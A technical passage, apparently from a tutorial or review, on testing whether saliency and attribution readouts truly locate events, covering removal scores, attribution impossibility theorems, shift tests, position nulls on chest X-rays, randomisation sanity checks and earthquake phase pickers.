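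Each series had 150 steps of random noise, with a pattern added at a random position. The pattern was a constant shift in level, a smooth pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. Both classes contained the same kind of pattern and differed only in its amplitude or length. In four datasets, the pattern lasted 60 steps, with an amplitude of 1 in class 0 and 2 in class 1. In the other four, the amplitude was 2, and the pattern lasted 30 steps in class 0 and 60 in class 1. Each of the eight datasets had 1,000 training series and 300 test series.

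They trained two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset. Accuracy was at least 90%, apart from 72% for InceptionTime on pulses of different strength. The readouts were gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion. To score them against the known positions, they computed the area A under the precision-recall curve and rescaled it:

A′ = (A − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the share of the series that the pattern covers, so that random scores give about 0 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For the degradation score, they replaced as many steps as the pattern contained with either zeros or random noise.

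Averaged over networks and readouts, the score against known positions was higher for class 1, which had the stronger or longer patterns, in seven of the eight datasets. But the degradation score was higher for class 0 in six of the eight. For example, on the dataset with sine waves of different strength, occlusion applied to the ResNet had an A′ of 0.31 for the weak waves and 0.68 for the strong ones. With zeros as the fill, its degradation scores were 0.56 for the weak waves and 0.23 for the strong ones.

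The two scores also agreed little within each class, where differences between classes could not hide agreement. Across individual series in the same dataset and class, their average rank correlation ranged from −0.18 to 0.29. Choosing the readout with the best removal score for a given series would therefore have revealed almost nothing about whether that readout marked the pattern.

Baer and colleagues suggest one reason a faithful readout could miss part of the labelled stretch. The network may respond only to the points where a pattern starts and ends, so the readout marks only those points. They suspect this happened with the level shifts, where both scores were fairly low and the two evaluations agreed better.

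The networks may also have been able to use the shortcut described earlier for planted oscillations, because the paper describes standardising every series. If each series was rescaled separately, the background around the sine waves of different strength would have a standard deviation of about 0.91 in class 0 and 0.75 in class 1. A faithful readout might then mark some of that background, and scoring against the known positions would count those marks as wrong.

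The experiment is therefore strong evidence that removal scores can't replace position labels, but it doesn't show which of the two scores described the networks better. The networks also had to distinguish strong patterns from weak ones. The two scores may agree more often when the task is to detect whether an event is present, because removing the event then turns the window into an example of the other class. Anyone can check this on their own classifier by planting events.

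### What an attribution leaves undetermined

Removal tests are necessary because an attribution's value doesn't determine how the classifier would respond to a change in the input. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* for every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A method is complete if its values sum to the change in output from the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features.

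The idea of the proof is easiest to follow with one feature. Let v be the loudness of a single frame, F(v) the classifier's output, and silence, v = 0, the baseline. Completeness forces the attribution to be

F(v) − F(0)

The attribution depends only on the values of F at the two ends of the range. Whether F is rising, falling or flat near the actual loudness doesn't affect it. Suppose F rises from 0 at v = 0 to 1 at v = 1, then falls back to 0 at v = 2. A frame with loudness 2 gets an attribution of zero, even though making it slightly quieter raises the output. Neural networks can easily represent functions like this.

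The general theorem concerns someone who uses the attribution to decide between two possible behaviours near the input, such as "the output rises with this feature" and "it falls". Let sensitivity be the guaranteed chance of detecting one behaviour when it holds, and specificity the guaranteed chance of not reporting it when the other holds. For any rule based on the attribution,

specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

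A coin flip achieves the same total. The guarantee must hold for every model in a rich class, so the theorem is about the worst case. Networks trained on real data might not be as bad as that worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues tested that possibility on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used attribution methods to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were near chance in almost every case. Gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. For images, both questions were about changing a single pixel by up to 10% of its range. Finding the rough position of a sound is easier, so these results don't contradict Dumpis and Virtanen's finding that integrated gradients can locate planted sounds.

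The theorem also requires the baseline to lie outside the range of changes considered, so it does not cover replacing a frame with the baseline itself. Attributions can mislead in that case too. Suppose a clip contains two equally clear barks and the classifier takes the maximum over frames. A method that treats the barks alike gives each half the score, although removing either one leaves the score unchanged and removing both reduces it to zero. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features fail even for some simple functions of one group of correlated features, and that scores for groups can succeed. This is a good reason to remove whole stretches, and combinations of stretches, instead of single frames.

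Several methods still work despite the theorem. Gradients reliably predict the effect of sufficiently small changes, and most attributions are correct for linear models. Querying the classifier directly also works if its output can't change faster than a known rate. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that about 20,000 evaluations would show whether a classifier responds to ten pixels of a watermark, with no false alarms and over 90% of real responses detected. The number of evaluations grows exponentially with the number of features, because they ask about every combination of small changes. Checking whether the score falls when a particular background replaces a particular stretch takes only one evaluation.

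### Moving the recording within the window

If we move a recording one second later within the window, the bark starts one second later, and a readout that follows the bark should move by one second too. This property is called equivariance. Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, measured it for classifiers whose output stays the same under shifts. Let g be a shift, G the set of all shifts, and e(x) the readout for window x. Their score is

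E = (1/|G|) Σ cos(e(g·x), g·e(x)), summed over all g in G

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps are proportional. The score compares the readout for the shifted window with the original readout after the same shift.

They tested attributions on 1,000 electrocardiograms by shifting the signals cyclically, so that whatever left one end re-entered at the other. Some methods' attributions moved exactly with the signal. Those from Gradient SHAP and a method that permutes features did not, because both methods compare the input with random baselines. To guarantee that attributions move with the signal (equivariance), the baseline must stay the same when shifted. Constant silence does, but a particular stretch of background noise doesn't.

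They also replaced the pooling step with a flattening layer, which gives every position its own weights, and trained the network on randomly shifted signals. The classifier's output stayed almost the same when the signal shifted, but its attributions moved with the signal much less consistently. Stable window scores are therefore weak evidence that a readout is stable.

The cosine score can be too high for flat maps. Suppose a readout is 2 on 8 frames and 1 on the other 92, and doesn't move when the recording shifts. If the recording shifts by at least 8 frames, the cosine similarity between the two compared maps is 116/124, or 0.94, which looks like near-perfect equivariance. Subtracting the minimum from each map first reduces the similarity to 0.

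For sound, a more direct version is to cut several windows from one longer recording and plot the time of the readout's peak in each. If three windows start one second apart and the middle of the bark is at 6.4 seconds in the first, it is at 5.4 and 4.4 seconds in the others. A readout that follows the bark should peak one second earlier in each successive window, whereas one that always marks the middle of the window peaks at 5.0 seconds in all three. This also avoids the problem that cyclic shifts can split a bark between the two ends of the window and create a join that never occurs in real audio.

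The edges of the window can still affect the scores, because a shift brings in new sound at one end and removes sound at the other, and padding gives frames near the edge different values from those in the middle. In a purely convolutional network, it helps to keep the bark at least half a receptive field from either end, which is 0.3 seconds for the convolutional layers of Dinkel and colleagues. With recurrent layers or unrestricted self-attention, the edges can influence every frame. Shifts should also be multiples of the time between output frames. Dumpis and Virtanen's network outputs one frame every 0.32 seconds, so its frame scores can't move by exactly 0.1 seconds.

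If the readout fails to move, the window scores help show why. If the score changes as the bark moves away from the edges, the classifier itself probably depends on position. If the score stays constant and only the map changes, the readout is the more likely cause.

A pass shows that the readout follows the recording instead of marking a fixed part of the window, but not that it marks the bark. Because the whole recording moves together, a readout that marks the loudest moment or the sound of the collar also passes. A readout that is always two seconds late passes perfectly too, as long as its peak stays inside the window. Moving a planted bark against a fixed background would at least separate the bark from the sounds around it.

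### Sliding the window along a continuous recording

A classifier can also locate an event without any readout. We run it on every ten-second window of a longer recording and note the start time of each window it labels "dog". We say the classifier *fires* on those windows.

Suppose an event lasts from time a to time b, a window of length W starts at time s, and the classifier fires whenever the window contains at least m seconds of the event. The window must reach at least m seconds past the start of the event, so s + W ≥ a + m. It must also start at least m seconds before the event ends, so s ≤ b − m. Provided that m is no longer than the event or the window, the classifier fires for

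a + m − W ≤ s ≤ b − m

The midpoint of this range is (a + b − W)/2. Adding W/2 gives (a + b)/2, the centre of the event. This doesn't depend on m, so we can find the centre without knowing how much of the event the classifier needs.

The length is a different matter. If R is the length of the firing range, then

R = (b − a) + W − 2m

so a short event and a small m can give the same range as a long event and a large m. Say W = 10 and the classifier fires for window starts from 3 to 9 seconds. The midpoint is 6, so the centre of the event is at 11 seconds. R is 6, so the event lasts 2m − 4 seconds, and several events fit:

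| Seconds of event needed, m | Event | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 to 13 seconds | 4 |
| 6 | 7 to 15 seconds | 8 |
| 10 | 3 to 19 seconds | 16 |

Since m can't exceed the length of the event or of the window, the event must last between 4 and 16 seconds. In general, its length lies between |W − R| and W + R. Testing only one start per second adds some uncertainty, because the true range could extend by almost a second at either end. The centre could then be anywhere from 10.5 to 11.5 seconds.

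Trying a second window length usually doesn't help. If m is fixed, shortening the window by 2 seconds shortens the firing range by 2 seconds, whatever the length of the event. There is more to learn if the classifier needs the event to fill a fixed share c of the window, as can happen with mean pooling. Then m = cW and

R = (b − a) + (1 − 2c)W

Using two window lengths gives two equations, which can be solved for c and the event's length. If the firing range is 6 seconds long with both 10-second and 8-second windows, c must be 1/2 and the event must last 6 seconds. This assumes that the classifier applies the same rule to both lengths, which is doubtful if it was trained on only one of them.

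The centre is correct only if the classifier treats every place in the window alike. Suppose instead that it fires only when the centre of the event lies in the first 6 seconds of the window. For an event centred at 9 seconds, it fires for window starts from 3 to 9, the same range as before. The calculation still gives 11, which is 2 seconds late. More generally, if the event's centre must lie between p and q seconds after the window starts, the estimate differs from the true centre by

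(W − p − q)/2

With p = 8 and q = 10, a classifier that responds only near the end of the window makes the event seem 4 seconds too early. The error is the same for every event, so averaging over many recordings doesn't reduce it.

Knowing roughly how long events last can reveal the problem without position labels. If the rule with a fixed m holds, a firing range of 6 seconds implies an event of at least 4 seconds. For a bark that lasts less than a second, the range should be more than 9 seconds, so a range of 6 seconds means the rule is wrong.

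Another check is to change the threshold for firing. A stricter threshold should raise m, which moves both ends of the range inwards by the same amount and leaves the midpoint unchanged. If the midpoint moves, the classifier's response may depend on the event's position in the window, or one end of the event may provide stronger evidence than the other, as with a bark that starts loudly and fades. A steady midpoint doesn't rule out bias, because a classifier that responds equally strongly throughout the first 6 seconds of the window, and not at all after that, gives the same wrong midpoint at every threshold.

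The method can also merge nearby events into one. Suppose a dog barks from 20.0 to 20.8 seconds and again from 26.0 to 26.8, and the classifier needs 0.3 seconds of either bark to detect it. It detects the first bark in windows that start between 10.3 and 20.5 seconds, and the second in windows that start between 16.3 and 26.5. These ranges overlap, so the calculation treats them as one range from 10.3 to 26.5 and puts a single event at 23.4 seconds, when the dog is silent. The ranges stay separate only if the gap between barks is longer than W − 2m, here 9.4 seconds, so the method suits rare events better than frequent ones.

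The calculation also gives the centre of whatever triggers the classifier. If the collar rattles for a second before each bark and the classifier uses only the rattle, every estimate will be slightly early. Changing the threshold, the window length or the step between windows wouldn't reveal this, because the same equations apply to the rattle and the bark.

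## Comparisons with chance, fixed positions and randomised networks

A localisation score means little until we know what a readout with no information about position would score. This chance score depends first on how much of the window the event fills. The table gives chance scores for two events in a clip of 100 frames.

| Baseline | Measure | Event of 8 frames | Event of 60 frames |
|---|---|---|---|
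| Choose one frame at random | pointing game | 8% | 60% |
| Mark every frame | IoU | 0.08 | 0.60 |
| Mark every frame | F1 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| Rank the frames at random | area under the ROC curve | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An F1 of 0.7 is therefore excellent for a bark but poor for a vacuum cleaner that runs for most of the clip. These baselines also don't account for events often being in certain parts of a clip, just as objects in photographs are often near the middle. People who upload clips often trim them around the interesting sound, so always guessing the same position can work far better than guessing at random.

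### Moving the predicted box

A position null changes only the position of the region that a readout marks, keeping its size the same. Qiu (2026) took this idea from Choe and colleagues' work on photographs and applied it to medical images in a single-author preprint, *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*. Qiu trained classifiers on ChestX-ray14, a collection of about 112,000 X-rays with labels that software had extracted from written reports, and scored localization against 984 hand-drawn boxes around eight kinds of finding.

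Qiu turned each readout's map into a box by a fixed rule: keep the positions above half of the map's range, and draw a box round the largest connected region. Qiu then made three comparison boxes by shifting this box, moving it to a random place, and moving it to the centre of the image. For each finding, the readout had to score higher than the best of these three. In the main comparison, a box counted as a hit if at least a tenth of its area lay inside the true box, which is a lenient standard.

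The table gives the results for one network, averaged over three training runs. PACE is Qiu's own method, described below. The counts leave out one finding that a fixed box solves.

| Readout | Accuracy, all eight findings | Strongest null | Findings on which it beat the null | Same, if IoU must reach 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 0.49 | 0.39 | 2 of 7 | 2 of 7 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.55 | 0.41 | 3 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
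| PACE | 0.61 | 0.38 | 5 of 7 | 6 of 7 |

A box of the right size in the wrong place thus scored about four fifths as much as CAM. A fixed box was sufficient for enlarged hearts, where the null scored 1.00. This confirms the earlier suspicion that a method does not need to locate the heart in an X-ray. Excluding enlarged hearts, CAM's average falls from 0.49 to 0.42. With two other network architectures, CAM and Grad-CAM again beat the null on only two to four of the seven remaining findings.

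Those counts are probably somewhat low, because each finding has only 79 to 180 boxes and choosing the strongest null on the same boxes used for the test makes that null harder to beat. In Qiu's simulations, this procedure gave a false win about 0.1% of the time, compared with 2% for a null chosen in advance. Accuracy alone was also a poor guide to whether a readout had located anything. Grad-CAM found only 13% of nodules, but in every training run it hit 7 to 10 nodules that the null missed, and the null hit none that Grad-CAM missed.

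The null may be too easy to beat in another respect. Fluid around the lungs (effusion) tends to collect at their base, so a readout that always marked the base could beat a box at the centre without using the image. Effusion accounts for 46% of CAM's margin over the null. A stricter null would put the box where each finding usually occurs.

The results were similar on CheXlocalize, a second dataset with 2,744 boxes on 584 images. CAM scored 0.65 against 0.61 for its null, and Grad-CAM scored 0.60, slightly below its null. Each method beat its null on two of eight findings.

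To check that the null could be beaten, Qiu took outlines that three radiologists had drawn for Saporta and colleagues' study and scored them against outlines by two others. The radiologists beat the null on four to seven of the seven or eight findings, depending on the measure and the rule for drawing boxes. Their lead over the readouts is less secure than the upper figure suggests. In the comparison that produced it, they beat the null on seven of eight findings, but when Qiu swapped the two groups and used the other radiologists' outlines as the prediction, those outlines beat it on four of eight. CAM beat it on three of eight by the same measure. The comparison also included only findings that both groups had marked, which made the radiologists' task easier.

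### Box size, thresholds and lost faithfulness

Swapping the groups mattered because one group drew smaller outlines, with a median area 0.68 times the other's. Box size affects readouts even more. The median box area was 5.9 times that of the true box for CAM, 2.8 times for Grad-CAM and 1.4 times for PACE. A box with 5.9 times the area of the true box can't have an IoU above 1/5.9, or 0.17, even if it contains the whole finding.

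PACE multiplies the CAM map by a map of how unusual each part of the X-ray looks. For each patch, it measures the distance to the most similar patch at the same position in 1,000 reference X-rays, using features from a network trained without disease labels. The unusualness map alone scored 0.50 at an IoU of 0.1, while CAM scored 0.48. Qiu doesn't claim that the two are equivalent, since the test could reliably detect only differences of about 0.045 or more. Still, the unusualness map scored in the same range as CAM without using the classifier or the finding in question, so a score of 0.48 is weak evidence that the classifier learned where findings are from the disease labels.

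With all 984 boxes pooled, PACE's accuracy at an IoU of 0.1 was 0.108 higher than CAM's. When Qiu raised CAM's threshold until its boxes were about the same size as PACE's, the gap shrank to 0.050. At an IoU of 0.5, CAM was more accurate at the usual threshold, but PACE was more accurate by 0.038 when the box sizes were matched.

The results also depended on the rule for turning a map into a box. Drawing the box round the region that contains the map's peak, instead of round the largest region, lowered PACE from 0.64 to 0.42 and put it behind CAM, which barely changed. PACE's maps tend to have several separate regions, so the rule determines which one is boxed. Qiu also had to choose PACE's settings on the boxes used for scoring, because the dataset has no others. With those settings unchanged on CheXlocalize, PACE scored 0.042 above Grad-CAM but 0.056 below CAM.

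PACE improved overlap but was less faithful to the classifier. Qiu made an occlusion map on a 16 by 16 grid and measured its rank correlation with each readout's map. The correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE, and PACE also had the lowest correlation on the other two architectures and on CheXlocalize. We would expect this because PACE multiplies a map of the classifier's evidence by something the classifier never used. PACE may help a doctor find an abnormality, but it is a worse guide to why the classifier reported one.

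### Exchanging maps between windows

Qiu's null requires position labels, because checking whether a moved box does worse requires knowing the true position. A version without position labels can use the classifier's score instead. This version is an inference from position nulls and removal tests, and Qiu did not test it.

The idea is to give each window another window's map. Take windows that the classifier confidently labels "dog", and let Aᵢ be the k highest-scoring frames in window i. Let D(i, A) be the drop in the classifier's score when we replace the frames A of window i with background. For each window, compare its own map with maps from several other windows j:

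X = mean over i of [ D(i, Aᵢ) − mean over j of D(i, Aⱼ) ]

If the readout contains no information specific to a window, another window's map does as much damage as the window's own map, and X is near zero.

Suppose removing the marked second of audio lowers the "dog" score from 0.95 to 0.05, a drop of 0.90. If barks are equally likely at any time, a second marked in a different clip covers about a tenth of the bark on average. If the drop is also proportional to the share of the bark removed, the exchanged maps lower the score by about 0.09, and X is 0.90 − 0.09 = 0.81. If every clip has its bark in the middle, the exchanged maps also cover the bark, and X is close to zero even for a perfect readout.

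That last result is correct, since a fixed guess would do as well on those clips, but it doesn't show whether the readout could find a bark elsewhere in the window. Cutting new windows from the original recordings at random offsets would test this. The two drops also need to be reported separately. Two large drops mean that the important frames are in the same place in every window, while two small drops may mean that the readout is unfaithful or that the clips contain several barks.

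*Probing, Attribution, and Attention in a Siamese Mouse-Dynamics Biometric Encoder*, a bachelor's thesis (Gahr, 2026), used a weaker version of this comparison on a network that recognises people from their mouse movements. Gahr deleted the events that each readout ranked highest and subtracted the effect of deleting events in random order. The gain over random was 0.178 for integrated gradients and 0.033 for the best set of attention weights, and one attention layer did worse than random. But a random order scatters the deletions, and scattered gaps often do less damage than one solid gap. Exchanged maps avoid this problem because they keep the typical shape of the marked region and any preference for certain times.

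The number of frames k must be the same for every map, and maps should come from different recordings, because two clips cut from one recording may share a bark. The test is partly circular for occlusion, which picks frames because blanking them lowers the score. Computing the map with one background and running the test with another reduces this problem. As with any removal test, a map with a large X may still mark the collar instead of the bark.

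### Randomising the weights or the labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two tests of whether a saliency map depends on what a network has learned. In the weight test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random values, layer by layer from output to input, and compared the maps before and after. In the label test, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network. A map that stays the same in either test can't reveal what the network learned from the labels.

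Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed the weight-randomisation test. The maps from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values on the way back through the network, hardly changed when the weights became random. They closely resembled the output of an edge detector, an untrained filter that marks sharp changes in brightness.

The result for integrated gradients depended on whether Adebayo and colleagues kept the signs of the values. When they ignored signs, the maps still resembled the originals after they had randomised much of the network, and the outline of a bird remained visible. When they kept signs, the rank correlation with the original maps fell to zero almost at once. The method multiplies each input by an average gradient, so random gradients make the signs random, but large inputs still tend to get large values. Anyone who averages absolute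 values over time, as Dumpis and Virtanen did, is using the version that keeps the input's structure.

Critics accepted that a map should depend on the network, but disputed the conclusions about particular methods. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had determined the results. In a picture of one handwritten digit on a black background, the digit is the only thing to mark, so a trained network and a random one may produce similar maps that are both correct.

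They built tasks in which the correct map should differ from a random network's. In one, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the label depended only on the first kind of object. In their examples, the trained network's map marked the espresso, while a random network's map marked both objects. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test. They judged the maps by eye, so the evidence is suggestive, but the same reasoning applies to sound. A clip with one bark in a silent room can't separate a trained network from a random one, so the test would need a clip that also contains another equally loud sound, such as a door slam.

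Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to using the randomisation test to rank methods. Maps score better the more they change, and a map of pure noise changes completely every time. They proved that uncorrelated noise gets nearly the best possible score on SSIM, the structural similarity measure commonly used to compare maps. The same effect improves the scores of noisy gradient maps. In a separate test that blurred the highest-ranked regions, guided backpropagation was clearly more faithful than plain or integrated gradients, although it had done worse under randomisation.

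Binder and colleagues also randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry values past a layer unchanged. The network's class scores stayed strongly correlated with the originals, so a faithful map should look similar too. They therefore recommend using the test only to check whether randomisation affects the map, not how much.

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One version averages each map over 50 slightly noisy copies of the input before comparing. The other stops comparing maps directly and measures how much more disordered they become:

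change = (H_random − H_trained) / H_trained

where H is the entropy of the map's values, a measure of how evenly they spread over their range. Both versions were usually more reliable than the original, though not always significantly so. In the entropy version, guided backpropagation ranked above plain gradients, reversing the 2018 order. All the real methods changed to some degree, so all passed the yes-or-no test. Yet randomly generated maps didn't always come last in the ranking, which is a good reason not to choose a readout by these scores.

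Recent work shows that the result of a randomisation test can depend heavily on the similarity measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the map built into an image network kept a cosine similarity of 0.963 with the original after full randomisation, but the overlap between the top 10% of patches was 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. The cosine was misleadingly high, for the same reason as with the flat maps in the shift test, and on its own would have suggested a clear failure. *GeoXplain* (2026) uses a better method for a weather-forecasting model, repeating the randomisation with five seeds and comparing the similarities with those of spatial noise. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out SSIM because of Binder and colleagues' results. Passing randomisation tests remains a minimum requirement, and *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that a method can pass both of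 the 2018 tests and still be uninformative.

### Why an untrained network can find a loud event

Map similarity doesn't measure how well a random network locates events, so we need to score its maps in the same way as the trained network's. Cao and Wu (2021), in *A Random CNN Sees Objects*, did this for photographs. They added up all the feature maps in the last layer of a ResNet-50, marked the positions above the average, and counted a box as correct if its IoU was at least 0.5.

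| Readout | Data | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of feature maps | ImageNet | 51.9% | 48.2% |
| Sum of feature maps | CUB birds | 44.8% | 41.8% |
| CAM | ImageNet | 52.9% | 33.8% |
| CAM | CUB birds | 50.0% | 26.0% |

Training added only three or four points to the score of the summed feature maps. It mattered much more for CAM, because CAM's class weights are learned. A map that doesn't use the class can therefore get a respectable score from an untrained network.

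Cao and Wu suggest that objects have more texture than their backgrounds, and that plain regions are more likely to produce zeros after ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. Replacing ReLU with a sigmoid or arctangent function lowered the scores. But exact zeros can't be the whole explanation, because softplus, a smoothed form of ReLU that never outputs exactly zero, raised the untrained network's score on CUB to 51.6%, above the trained network's.

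For sound, a short calculation shows how loudness can produce the same effect. Suppose a frame has amplitude a and a spectrum p scaled to length 1, and a filter w has independent random weights with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, the filter's average response is

E[max(0, a × w·p)] = a / √(2π) ≈ 0.40 a

The summed output of many random filters depends on a frame's amplitude, not on the type of sound, so barks, slams and speech of equal amplitude get the same total. A frame 20 decibels louder has ten times the amplitude and gets ten times the total. If a clip has one loud bark over a quiet background, an untrained network's map will peak on the bark.

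Later layers can preserve the difference. Binder and colleagues calculated how often small values outweigh large ones in a neuron with random weights. Say the 8 bark frames each have a value of 10 and the other 92 have a value of 1. If the bark's total contribution is positive, the probability that the background contributes more is

½ − (1/π) arctan(10 / √(92/8)) ≈ 0.10

So the bark dominates about 90% of the time, even though the background has over ten times as many frames.

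The parts of the input that an untrained network highlights depend on the size of the input numbers, which need not follow loudness. On a decibel scale where silence is a large negative number, the first calculation would make the network highlight silence instead. Normalising the input changes the pattern again. It is therefore worth running the untrained network on the actual inputs, with several random seeds, before assuming what it will highlight.

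Network structure can also favour certain times. In Gahr's recurrent network, the average position of the important events, on a scale from 0 at the start to 1 at the end, was between 0.55 and 0.60 for every input feature. In untrained networks of the same design, the average was between 0.66 and 0.83. The late emphasis therefore came from the architecture rather than from training, which had moved it earlier.

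Signal energy is the simplest baseline for sound, and a necessary one. It scores each frame by the sum of its squared amplitudes, without a network. A position null can't replace it, because a readout that marks the loudest second will beat a randomly moved copy of itself whenever the event is loud. Exchanged maps can't replace it either, because removing the loudest second of a dog clip often removes the bark. A readout that does no better than energy may still produce accurate maps, but they are not evidence that the network learned where barks are.

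The energy baseline should go through the same thresholds and scoring as the readout. It should also be tested on clips with one obvious event, given the unexplained failure of Dumpis and Virtanen's energy baseline. Clips with a louder sound outside the event are the most informative, because the readout and the baseline should disagree on them.

### How many windows the comparison needs

When we score a readout and its null on the same windows, only the windows where one hits and the other misses help to tell them apart. Let q be the share of such windows, and d the difference between the two hit rates. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of windows is roughly

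n ≈ 7.85 × q / d²

Suppose the readout hits in 49% of clips and its null hits in 39%, as with CAM on chest X-rays, so the difference d is 0.10. If only the readout hits in 17% of clips and only the null hits in 7%, q is 0.24. Then n is 7.85 × 0.24 / 0.01, or about 190 clips. Detecting a difference of 0.05 with the same q would take about 750 clips.

By this formula, Qiu's 79 to 180 boxes per finding can reliably reveal only differences of at least about 0.10 to 0.15, even before correcting for testing seven findings. A readout that fails to beat the null on one finding may therefore still have located it to some extent. Much smaller samples are enough when the null almost never hits. If the readout and the null disagree on only six clips and the readout hits on all six, the probability of a split this uneven in either direction by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.03.

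All these figures assume that the windows are independent. Windows cut from the same recording share a dog, a room and a microphone, so they add less information than windows from separate recordings. With m windows per recording and a correlation r between their outcomes, the required number of windows is multiplied by 1 + (m − 1)r. For five windows per recording and r = 0.5, the factor is 3, so about 570 clips from 114 recordings are needed instead of 190 independent clips.

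## Detectors in use: what fixed event positions and correlated context do

Training windows are usually cut from longer recordings, and where the cuts fall affects what a classifier can learn about position. Suppose an editor cuts every "dog" clip so that the bark starts 6 seconds in. A network can then label the clips using only the sound around 6 seconds, and a readout that always marks 6 seconds is right every time. Neither shortcut works if the cuts fall at random.

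To cut a clip so that a bark starts 6 seconds in, an editor has to know when the dog barked. The clip's label therefore gives the bark's position, even though it looks like a presence label. Seismologists have built several successful detectors from windows cut this way, so the accuracy of those detectors is not evidence that presence labels are enough.

### Earthquake arrivals at a fixed place in the window

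An earthquake sends out fast P waves and slower S waves, and seismologists locate it from when they reach different stations. Ross, Meier and colleagues (2018), in *Generalized Seismic Phase Detection with Deep Learning*, trained a network to classify four-second windows as P wave, S wave or noise. They centred the P and S windows on arrival times that analysts had marked. Each noise window started five seconds before a P arrival and so ended one second before it. The training data therefore had no windows whose only arrival was near an edge, and did not determine how the network should respond to them.

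To time arrivals in a continuous record, Ross and colleagues moved the window forward in steps of 0.1 seconds. Wherever the probability of a P or S wave exceeded 0.98, they took the centre of the highest-scoring window as the arrival time. This is the sliding method described earlier, except that the event's position in the window is known. They noticed that the network seemed to detect mainly the onsets of waves, probably because of the centring. When a window held several waves, the network tended to classify the one nearest the centre. It could learn to favour the centre because its last layers were fully connected, with separate weights for each position.

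The response claim looks sound here. The network was trained only on data from southern California, yet it detected the P wave of the magnitude 7.0 Kumamoto earthquake in Japan at every station within 100 km. If it had relied on a quirk of the Californian instruments, it would probably not have worked there. The recovery claim also holds, but with help from the analysts' times.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning for seismic phase detection and picking in the aftershock zone*, measured how accurate such timing can be. Their windows were 20 seconds long, with the arrival always 5 seconds in. Each of the network's 11 layers halved the time resolution, reducing 2,000 samples to about one frame, so the last layer had no time axis from which to read the arrival. They recovered the times by sliding the window in steps of 0.1 seconds and finding the peak in the smoothed log ratio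 of wave probability to noise probability. The errors had a standard deviation of 0.14 seconds for P waves and 0.29 seconds for S waves, compared with 0.67 and 1.70 seconds for a conventional method.

The picks were also 0.079 seconds early on average for both kinds of wave. This suggests a constant offset in the method, which a user could measure on a few marked arrivals and subtract.

A network can also learn to output the arrival time directly, but if every four-second window were centred on the arrival, a network that always answered "2 seconds" would make no errors. *P-wave arrival picking and first-motion polarity determination with deep learning* (Ross, Meier and Hauksson, 2018) avoided this by shifting each window at random by up to half a second either way. The errors of a constant answer would then have a standard deviation of 0.29 seconds. The network's errors had a standard deviation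 of 0.023 seconds, excluding a few extreme outliers, so it must have used the waveform.

### When the windows don't fix the time precisely

Münchmeyer, Woollam and colleagues (2021), in *Which picker fits my data?*, retrained the four-second classifier and several other models on common datasets. They say the arrival in the original windows was somewhere between seconds 1 and 3, which is a looser description than the original paper gives. They could not guarantee that range in their own windows, so they changed the training target to a probability that is 1 for an arrival at the centre and falls along a bell curve on either side. They also tested the original target.

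The table gives the mean absolute error for P waves, in seconds. GEOFON and NEIC contain mostly distant earthquakes, whose onsets are harder to time. EQTransformer is a larger model that reads 60 seconds at once and learns from position labels.

| Dataset | Four-second classifier, original target | Four-second classifier, bell-curve target | EQTransformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ETHZ | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
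| INSTANCE | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Iquique | 0.34 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| SCEDC | 0.39 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| STEAD | 0.22 | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| GEOFON | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 |
| NEIC | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.06 |

On the first five datasets, the bell curve cut the average error from 0.36 to 0.15 seconds, probably because a yes-or-no target gives neighbouring windows the same label. If every window with the arrival between seconds 1 and 3 is labelled "P", the ideal score is flat over two seconds of window positions. A peak placed at random in that range would be off by half a second on average.

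The two versions were about equally good at telling earthquakes from noise. Their AUCs were within 0.01 of each other on five of the six datasets used for that test, so detection scores would rarely have revealed the difference in timing.

Münchmeyer and colleagues reject EQTransformer's error of 0.06 seconds on NEIC, apparently the best result on the hardest data, as an artefact. Every NEIC arrival is at the same position in its 60-second trace, so a model that takes the entire trace as input can output that position without detecting the arrival. The four-second classifier couldn't do this, because its input doesn't include the window's position in the trace.

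During training, they had tried to break this dependence with cyclic shifts, which wrap the recording around the ends of the window. This wasn't enough, possibly because the shift leaves a join where the recording's original start and end meet. If the arrival is always at 30 seconds in a 60-second window, a 10-second shift moves it to 40 seconds and puts the join at 10. The join is always half a window from the arrival, so a network that detects the join can work out the arrival time. The shifts did help somewhat. On other datasets, the NEIC-trained model did worse than other NEIC-trained models, but better than a constant answer would have.

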